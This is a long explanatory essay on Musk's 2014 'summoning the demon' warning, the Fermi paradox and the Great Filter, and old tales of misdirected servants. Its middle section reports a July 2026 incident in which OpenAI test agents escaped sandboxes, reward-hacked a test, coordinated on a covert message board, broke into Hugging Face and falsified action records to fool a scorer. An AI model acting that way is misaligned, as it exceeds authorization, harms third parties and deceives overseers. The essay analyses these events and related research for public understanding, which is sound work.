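# The "Summoning the Demon" Warning About Superintelligent Machines, and the Fermi Paradox

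## What the warning claims, and how the silent sky came into it

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported the remark in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk was arguing by analogy that people are about to build something more capable than themselves and wrongly believe they can control it. The idea dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer still, so it would be important for that machine to be docile.

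A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning, persuasion and research. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned machine may work very well, and without malice, toward a goal that nobody meant to give it.

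### Six claims

Musk's sentence depends on four claims, and using it to explain the absence of visible aliens requires two more.

- Control: makers trust safeguards that will fail.
- Aim: the machine's aims will differ from what its makers wanted.
- Power: a more capable mind with other aims would take control, and nobody could undo this.
- Arrival: such machines will come soon enough to matter.
- Generality: nearly every technological civilization makes the same mistake.
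- Silence: the result leaves nothing that we could see.

The claims about control, aim, power and arrival concern the danger to the makers, and they depend on one another. A wrong aim does little harm if the safeguards hold, and a failed safeguard may not matter much if the aim is right. People can usually repair an engineering failure and try again, but the machine's power would make the failure permanent. If the claim about arrival is false, the danger may be just as real but less urgent, because people in a later century would face it.

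All four can be true while generality and silence are false. Suppose that building a superintelligence would end a civilization one time in three. That would be a terrible risk for the people alive at the time, but it would not explain the silent sky, because two civilizations in three would survive.

Each claim has a case that tests it especially hard. Musk's story of the man who is sure he can control the demon tests the claim about control. The tales of the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and King Midas, where the magic works but the wish goes wrong, test the claim about aim. The comparison of superintelligent machines to a second, cleverer species tests the claim about power, and the retort that worrying about them is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars tests the claim about arrival. The astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI ends nearly every civilization tests the claim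 about generality. The objection that machines which replaced their makers should themselves be visible tests the claim about silence.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. But the technology has advanced a lot since 2014. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI is improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. METR rates the length of a task by how long it takes a human. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites figures from the news outlet The Information, according to which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one human work week, and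 that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and probably best treated as approximate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more striking claim the same month, reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. One of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen. Anthropic was describing its own product shortly before a stock market listing.

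There is also good evidence that these systems fall well short of the definition of superintelligence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Faisal likewise describes the models as weaker than people at tasks that call for judgment and have no checkable answer. But the models are capable enough for researchers to test claims about control and aim on real machines, which nobody could do with the machines Turing and Good had in mind.

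### Fermi's question

The Fermi paradox arose separately from the warning. It is the puzzle that other civilizations could have arisen in many places, yet we have seen no sign of any. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory where everybody was.

For decades the story was close to hearsay. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, reconstructed the conversation from letters he requested in 1984 and 1985 from Fermi's three companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. York thought the year was probably 1951, but Konopinski remembered talk of a recent *New Yorker* cartoon in which flying saucers accounted for New York's missing trash cans. Jones found the cartoon in the issue of 20 May 1950, which suggests the conversation took place that summer. All three remembered the question. Teller recalled that everyone laughed because Fermi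 had changed the subject without warning, yet they all understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

Fermi's own answer to his question is less certain. York recalled that Fermi estimated in turn the chances of earthlike planets, of life on them, of humans given life, and of the rise and duration of high technology. Frank Drake's equation later made this kind of chain familiar. As York remembered it, Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He then suggested possible reasons they had not: interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough. York warned that he was hazy about these last remarks, and Teller remembered little more than a comment on how far Earth is from the centre of the galaxy. The idea that civilizations cut themselves short may go back to that lunch, but the evidence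 is York's uncertain memory 34 years later.

The puzzle remains despite the distances between stars. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered self-copying probes, spacecraft that land, mine raw material, build replicas of themselves and send them onward. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and he estimated that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might take twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so there has been ample time. Even if most civilizations preferred to stay at home, a single exception could fill the galaxy.

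### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson turned this puzzle into a question about humanity's own prospects. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosion of colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine. So at least one step must be very improbable, however easy it looks. Hanson calls whatever stops nearly everything along this path the Great Filter.

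A small invented example shows how the filter works. Take a billion suitable planets and only three steps, and multiply the probabilities.

| | Every step fairly easy | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life begins | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Life leads to a technological civilization | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| That civilization lasts and spreads visibly | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
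| Expected civilizations at humanity's stage | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Expected civilizations that we could see | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If every step is fairly easy, we should see many civilizations, but we see none, so something in that column is wrong by a factor of at least 100,000. One explanation is that life is much less likely to begin, which would be an early filter, before humanity's present stage. Another is that civilizations are much less likely to survive and expand, which would be a late filter, still ahead of us. Astronomers would see the same empty sky in either case, but a civilization at our stage has a one in ten chance of going on to spread if the filter is early, and one in ten million if it is late.

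This is why Bostrom hoped that probes to Mars would find only dead rock. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, the first step could hardly be a one-in-ten-million event, and more of the improbability would have to lie in later steps. Microbes would be bad news, and a vertebrate fossil would be far worse, because it would suggest that many more of the past steps were not the improbable ones. Hanson points out that the discovery would tell us little if the microbes had merely travelled from one planet to the other. He applies the same reasoning to radio signals from aliens, so that each failed search is mildly good news.

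### How much of the filter is behind us

To find candidates for an early filter, Bostrom looks in the history of life for transitions that happened only once and took a very long time even after their preconditions were in place. Flight and sight fail this test because they evolved several times. The step from simple to complex cells passes because it took some 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened once.

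A long delay before an evolutionary step shows less than one might think about how hard the step was. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, when the locks need on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. In the rare hours when all five locks open, the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, because any attempt in which they took much longer ran out of time. We too are looking back on a successful attempt, so the fossil record may help us distinguish hard steps from easy ones, but not from nearly impossible ones.

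Our own existence does not settle the matter either. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a billion billion. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, and it means we cannot conclude that intelligent life must arise in many places just because it arose here.

Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps. In his worked example, he counted about eleven hard steps and noted that an average factor of one hundred at each would be enough to explain the silence. One of those steps was humanity's avoiding self-destruction in the near future, and in the concluding version he put the chance of that at about one percent. The even split across steps was only an illustration, but it shows that a filter can lie mostly in the past and still leave a great deal of danger ahead.

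Other explanations for the silence need only a smaller filter, or none. Travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, in which case the silence is weaker evidence about survival. Or advanced civilizations may be keeping Earth as a sort of nature reserve. Hanson concluded that this would require remarkable coordination, because a single dissenter with the energy of one star could send a signal detectable across the universe. Bostrom thought the idea was impossible to rule out, but set it aside as less plausible than the alternatives.

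### Where machines came in

AI was part of this discussion almost from the start. Hanson wrote the first version of his essay in August 1996. By 21 September, a mailing-list correspondent, Hara Ra, had suggested that the filter might lie ahead, and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems "or the whole thing comes down". In *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) replied that a filter ahead would leave humanity about one chance in 10²⁰ of starting an expanding wave of colonization. He wrote that anyone who believed this should become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters.

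Bostrom's list of possible disasters includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and permanent global tyranny, so even firm proof of a late filter would not show that machines were the cause. He also explains why a serious danger may be a poor candidate for the filter. Asteroid strikes are a poor candidate because some civilizations would escape them by luck. So is a collapse that lasts a thousand years, because the survivors have hundreds of millions of years to recover. A technology could be the filter if virtually every advanced civilization discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to permanent disaster.

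That requirement is severe. The late-filter column has a million civilizations. If superintelligent machines destroyed 99 of every 100, 10,000 would remain, and if only one in ten of those spread, a thousand would be visible. Explaining the silent sky this way therefore requires a far higher failure rate than anyone needs to assume to be frightened for humanity.

The silent sky raises a different difficulty, because machines that killed everyone might still exist afterwards and could travel through space themselves. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to travel, so the sky would stay silent. Hanson's examples of possible galactic colonizers include self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, and Bostrom's probes are controlled by an artificial intelligence. In both accounts, the machines can colonize the galaxy with or without their makers.

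## Musk's demon: the maker who is sure he can keep control

Before machines could replace their makers, they would have to escape their makers' control. Musk described that loss of control at MIT on 24 October 2014, while taking questions after an interview at a symposium on aeronautics and astronautics. In the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, someone asks him whether he plans to enter the field of artificial intelligence, what he thinks of it in general, and whether it is close to ready. Musk answered only the second question. He said that, if he had to guess, AI was probably our biggest existential threat. He was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, so that people would not "do something very foolish". He then compared developing AI to summoning a demon, as in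 stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it. "Doesn't work out," said Musk. The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL would be easy, a puppy dog compared with what he had in mind.

Musk had been saying similar things all year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* recalls that in June he told CNBC he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on developments. In August he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. People mostly reacted with amusement to his October warning. The Daily Dot advised its readers to get hooded robes and cursed amulets, and Silicon Republic asked where Iron Man would be without his loyal AI assistant. The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that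 worrying about AI was irrelevant in a world with mass surveillance and unwinnable wars, and that we might well pollute the Earth beyond repair before any of it worked. His argument was about priorities and didn't address whether anyone could control a superintelligent machine.

Musk had also discussed the Fermi paradox a few weeks earlier with Ross Andersen in "Exodus", an interview for the magazine Aeon. The Frailest Thing (2014), a blog on technology and culture, quotes the passage. Musk suggested that we might be living in a simulation, or that an advanced civilization might be watching us like mould in a petri dish. But he worried that, given our present level of technology, "something strange has to happen to civilisations", and he meant strange in a bad way. He said there might be a great many dead civilizations that never left their planet.

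In Hanson's terms this is a late filter. Musk did not name a cause in that passage, and the remedy he proposed was to settle Mars. A settlement there would be decent insurance against an asteroid or a nuclear war on Earth, but much poorer against a machine that can build rockets. His two worries that autumn fit together less neatly than they seem to, and he did not connect them in either remark.

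### The argument inside the story

The argument is roughly that some people are about to make something whose abilities they do not fully know. They design safeguards around the abilities they expect it to have, and they are sure the safeguards will work even though they cannot test them on something that does not exist yet. When it arrives and can do something they did not expect, the safeguards fail.

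Musk is criticizing the summoner's confidence. Kedmey quotes the end of the story as "Didn't work out", but the transcript has "Doesn't", which makes it a rule about all such stories. The story doesn't explain why the demon is hostile, and it doesn't need to, because demons are hostile by definition. Machines are not, so anyone who accepts the whole analogy accepts a claim about the machine's aims without an argument for it.

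The stories are also a biased sample, because people don't retell the ones in which the holy water worked. In reality, people routinely contain dangerous things, such as lethal viruses in laboratories and nuclear reactors in power stations. There have been leaks and accidents, some of them terrible, but engineers have learned from them. A defender of Musk can reply that a virus does not search for a way out. A safeguard against something that does has to cope with the best route it can find, not just with whatever happens to go wrong by accident. If it is cleverer than the designers, they may never have considered that route. This is the serious idea in Musk's remark, and presumably why he thought HAL would be easy by comparison.

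Musk's story is better read as a warning that the people summoning the demon are bad judges of their own safeguards, so somebody else should check them. He asked for government oversight in the same answer. If the demon always got out, as the story literally implies, oversight would be useless and the only sensible advice would be never to summon it. The warning could be true even if control is possible, and we now have some evidence about how well makers judge their own safeguards.

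### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer over many steps. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no internet access and no contact with the other agents.

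Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two of its employees and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Together, the accounts give the following sequence of events.

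| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access | A team inside OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over an internal software service | |
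| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | Security staff closed the known route and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board; OpenAI resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regained internet access | |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials, broke in and spread | |
| 13 July | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
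| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | Agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its part |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

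It began with an agent that had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken through the weakness the agent has to use. This was unintentional, because it is often hard to tell in advance which programs these are. The agent posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed on the board.

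The agents broke into Hugging Face for a strangely small purpose. Early on they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. (Words like "concluded" describe the reasoning that these models write out before they act, and the argument doesn't depend on whether anything lies behind the words.) Hundreds of them broke in largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first evening and received full marks.

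This is reward hacking, scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure, on a scale nobody had reported before. The agents also coordinated extensively. One, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would help the rest but probably ruin the recruits' own chances.

Many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. "Could be risky. Yet goal solution," one reasoned about attacking an unrelated company. Another wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had paused went ahead as if someone with authority had given permission. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 percent of them quickly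 joined in. Some agents refused, including one that called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." A few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in some places, all in small and obvious trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agent was trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a human. This is somewhat reassuring, but a record that fools a scorer would probably also fool a hurried person.

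METR's investigators describe the limits of their evidence at length. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that OpenAI made no unexplained redactions that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents too charitably. They found no sign that it lied to them, but admit that they might not have noticed.

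Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they had broken into another real system, a customer's workload on the cloud service Modal, which they used as a base. METR also mentions similar improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the behaviour does not seem limited to one laboratory. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and works on AI risk, argues in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the Hugging Face incident is the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that a human who did what the AIs did would have committed a serious felony.

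### Was it only a badly built test?

The obvious reply is that OpenAI set up the test badly, and most of the evidence for this comes from its own findings. The company had reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do. It gave them tasks with no solution and no good way to stop. It had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. By its estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise stresses the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On this reading, the lesson is a practical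 one, that developers should run their monitoring during tests and avoid giving models impossible tasks.

But the man in Musk's story could draw up a list like that afterwards, since he too had safeguards and something was wrong with them. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI found one route and closed it, but a new message board was running within about a day of the restart. Some of its staff had seen the message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what it meant. These failings are ordinary in a busy organization, so there is good reason to expect them again.

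Testing also carries a risk that more careful laboratory practice will not remove. To find out how dangerous a model is, a laboratory has to let it attempt dangerous tasks, since otherwise the test measures how often the model refuses. So the tests that bring out the most dangerous abilities tend to be the ones in which the model's own restraints are weakest, and safety then depends on containment.

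OpenAI's reassuring figures warrant some caution because it produced them after the incident, and after improving its monitors with what it had learned from it. A hundredfold drop is also less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If, for illustration, one agent in a hundred would have tried to break out under test conditions before the improvement, one in ten thousand would afterward, and a batch of 30,000 agents would still contain about three. Even a few could matter, since a single agent started the message board in July and the others found it.

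Defenders and critics of OpenAI mostly accept the same facts but disagree about what to expect next time. After a failure, people can find a fault in any set-up, so blaming the set-up would be more convincing if someone said in advance which set-up counts as sound. OpenAI has now partly done this. It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all trial-and-error training and all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If agents escape under those rules, it will be much harder to say that the rules were never really in force.

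The incident is strong evidence for the weaker reading of Musk's story. A leading laboratory with specialist security staff trusted safeguards that failed, and it needed outside help to establish what had happened. The incident gives less support to the stronger claim that safeguards will always fail against a sufficiently capable machine. The agents got in each other's way and, as far as METR could tell, never found a general method for cheating. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest, and OpenAI later sealed off the research model. People regained control, but these machines were far from superintelligent, and nobody knows what would happen with one that was.

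The recovery is less reassuring because the best safeguard in OpenAI's account depends on agents writing down their plans where a monitor can read them. The agents in July worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to falsify the record of their reasoning, and METR is not sure why. If later models reason less openly, that safeguard will weaken. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last we will get.

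### Where the demon fits, and where it misleads

The word "summoning" fits better than it seemed to in 2014. Engineers choose a modern AI model's architecture, training text and system of rewards, run the training process, and then examine the result, rather than writing the model line by line. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, described the work on large language models as summoning ghosts rather than building animals. He meant that these models are a kind of distillate of human writing, and that training has shaped them very differently from how evolution shaped living things.

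The July incident bears this out. Although OpenAI made the agents, nobody there told them to set up a message board, and its researchers had to infer where the habit came from. They believe that it spread from training in which some models had permission to work together, and that models carried the behaviour over to settings where they had no such permission. They also found that a complicated kind of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then rewarded it.

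But a demon has its nature before anyone summons it, whereas a model gets its dispositions from training, which people can change. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks and for stopping or asking for help, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. This may not work well enough, but people who take the metaphor too seriously may overlook the possibility of changing a model in ways a summoner cannot change a demon.

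The metaphor also implies malice, which is wrong for the one big case we have. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. METR found that agents joined the attack because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Companies deliberately train these models to be helpful. Someone watching for malice would have had no warning in July before the servers were compromised.

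The demon image also suggests magic. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to that word because sceptics used to say that of course AI would be dangerous if someone could magically get billions of dollars of computing power, and companies then got the billions by normal methods. The agents in July also used ordinary methods: exposed passwords, unpatched software and a great deal of patient work. Calling this sorcery makes the danger sound like superstition to people who do not believe in sorcery, and makes defence sound hopeless to people who half believe in it, even though much of the defence consists of things like closing accounts and reading logs.

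### Myth and marketing

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, criticized talk of AI as a new kind of creature in "The Myth of AI", a conversation published on the website Edge in November 2014, within weeks of Musk's remark. He thought such talk had become a sort of faith, and that it hid the many people whose work the programs draw on, such as the translators behind machine translation. He also argued that the danger comes from whatever lets a program act on the world, so the problem with an armed drone is the gun, however clever or stupid the software is.

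Several scientists replied on the same site. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered that the concern was about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal, not machines that mysteriously come alive. Lanier's point about guns has weakened in the last few years, because an agent that works through a computer can do harm with only a network connection, and nearly all useful agents have one.

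Other critics were ruder. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk. The web developer Maciej Ceglowski made the most interesting version of the charge in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He objected to the arguments themselves, but he also recommended looking at them from outside. He argued that when a small group of clever people predicts the end of the world, promises near-immortality if all goes well, and asks for money and devotion, one may reasonably walk away without refuting every step, because most such groups have been wrong.

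Ceglowski is partly right. Someone with no time to examine an argument can fairly judge it by the arguments it resembles, and so give this one a low starting probability. But that is only a starting probability. Many religions have predicted floods, and a person who lives below a cracked dam should still inspect the dam. The resemblance to religion helps explain why people find the idea attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether a sandbox will hold.

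Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology, added the charge of self-interest in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). He borrowed an old observation that Prohibition in the United States suited both the Baptists who believed in it and the bootleggers who made money from it. He argued that some of those who warn about AI are sincere, and others are company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. He also held that AI is mathematics and code, that people control it, and that fear of AI is unscientific because nobody has said what would prove that fear wrong.

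A speaker's interests matter when we have only their word, and much less when other people can check the evidence. Musk's remark at MIT was an analogy and a guess from a man who had already invested in AI companies, so nobody should believe in the demon on his authority. Andreessen has an interest too, as do most people who know enough about AI to be worth listening to. Andreessen's demand for a testable claim was fair, and a modest version of the control claim now meets it. Agents will sometimes reach systems outside an environment their makers believe to be sealed, even when instructed to keep to one method. This happened in July 2026. It does not establish anything about superintelligence, but it is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that people control AI.

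Some suspected that the incident itself was marketing, but that now seems unlikely. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, linked to a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether this was the first known runaway agent or a very bad marketing stunt. The question was reasonable in July, since a company may benefit from appearing to have built a dangerously clever machine. But the victim disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and METR has since read the message board. OpenAI's own account also includes warnings that its staff saw and did not pass on.

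### Whether the stories themselves do harm

A better version of the complaint about myths is that Musk's warning might help bring about what it warns of. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of machines that turn on their makers, such as HAL, and would also include Musk's demon. If a model learns from those stories how an AI is expected to behave, it might behave that way.

Researchers have started to test this by experiment. For "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of invented documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to cheating on its tests and the other saying it does not cheat. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tampered with the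 tests in programming tasks. The usual further training, which teaches a model to be a helpful assistant, removed the most severe behaviour.

In "Alignment Pretraining" (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues varied the text from which a model first learns language. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards but large enough to answer questions about how an AI should act in a given situation. Some models got extra synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly, and others got extra documents about AIs that behave well. The bad examples made misaligned answers more common. The good examples had a much larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned answers from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

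So what people write about AI does seem to make some difference to what AI does, but people need not stop warning about it. In the second experiment, the largest change came from adding accounts of machines that behave well, which a company can do without silencing anyone. The models were also small, and answering questions about imagined situations is very different from running for days on real computers. OpenAI traced the July behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorized communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. All four can be explained without horror stories. The agents did sometimes call themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and they may have picked up those words from such stories, but that is a guess.

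### Better me than someone else

At MIT, Musk never answered when asked whether he planned to enter the field. Just over a year later, in December 2015, he helped found OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit laboratory. He has described it as a counterweight to Google. He left its board in 2018 and became one of its fiercest critics. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The same year, he founded his own AI company, xAI. When he presented it that July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way.

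Musk could have believed his own warning and still invested in AI. People who are afraid of something often want to be close to it, and he was already giving this as his reason for investing in 2014. But his sincerity doesn't affect whether the safeguards will hold. Many others in the industry share his reasoning: someone will build superintelligence whatever I do, I would be more careful than they would, so it is better that I build it.

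Each step of the argument can fail. Whether the technology is inevitable depends partly on how many capable people believe it is and start companies. The conclusion also assumes that a careful builder replaces a careless one, when usually both end up building. Suppose a rival's system has a 20 percent chance of escaping control with disastrous results, and the newcomer's, thanks to greater care, has only a 10 percent chance. If the newcomer replaces the rival, the risk halves. If both go ahead and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. Competition could raise the risk further by making them hurry.

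The argument has some merit. If a dozen companies will build these systems anyway, one more adds little risk, and a careful company among the leaders might develop safeguards that the others copy, or persuade a government to require them. In the example, the newcomer would leave the total risk unchanged if his work cut the rival's risk from 20 percent to about 11 percent. That would be difficult, but a new monitoring method might conceivably achieve it.

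That leaves the belief that one's own safeguards will be better than other people's. Musk gave this same belief to the man with the pentagram. Every founder can hold it, but they cannot all be right. Musk helped start OpenAI on more or less this reasoning, later decided that the company could not be trusted, and used the same reasoning to start another. The agents that got out in July 2026 were OpenAI's.

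## The sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and King Midas: the servant with the wrong aim

A maker whose safeguards held would still have to tell the machine what to do, and several old stories are about people who do this badly. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy alone in his master's house puts a spell on a broom so that it will fetch water for a bath. The broom fills the tub and keeps going, because the boy has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, but both halves carry on fetching water until the master returns and stops them. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a father wishes on a magic charm for £200. A man from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company will pay £200 in compensation. King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then can no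 longer eat because his wish is granted.

In all three stories the magic carries out the order and the result is ruinous. No one wishes the apprentice or Midas harm, and the broom, unlike Musk's demon, has no malice toward the boy. Some stories of this kind do contain malice. The genie whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* has sworn to kill his rescuer, and in Jacobs's tale a holy man enchanted the paw to teach people not to meddle with fate.

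The three also make different mistakes. The apprentice knows what he wants but cannot tell the broom when to stop. The father doesn't rule out terrible ways of getting the money. Midas says exactly what he means but is wrong about what would be good for him. A servant with common sense would have spared the apprentice and the father, but Midas needed one that asked whether he had considered that his food would turn to gold too.

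### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science, turned the stories into an argument about engineering. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change course. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, he argued, but understanding may take them longer than the machine takes to act, so they could step in too late, like a driver who has working brakes but reacts too slowly to avoid a wall.

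Wiener's best example was a checkers program at IBM. It compared the past games it had won with those it had lost, and adjusted how much weight it gave to things like the mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. Nobody had chosen those weights, and Wiener thought the designers of such machines would have no effective understanding of how the machines reached their conclusions.

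Controlling a machine requires information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a nerve disease in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. In the same way, people may be able to turn a machine off but not know until too late that they should. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Every part of the factory works perfectly, but its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

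Wiener's other, grimmer example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars to train it, so it has to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules while the country is destroyed. This is an early description of reward hacking. Wiener concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

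The condition in that sentence is easy to overlook. An owner who visits his warehouse every Friday loses at most a week's bottles. Wiener expected machines to become harder to control as they improved, partly because of their speed. He compared the problem to that of a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought nobody could have both completely.

### Samuel's refutation

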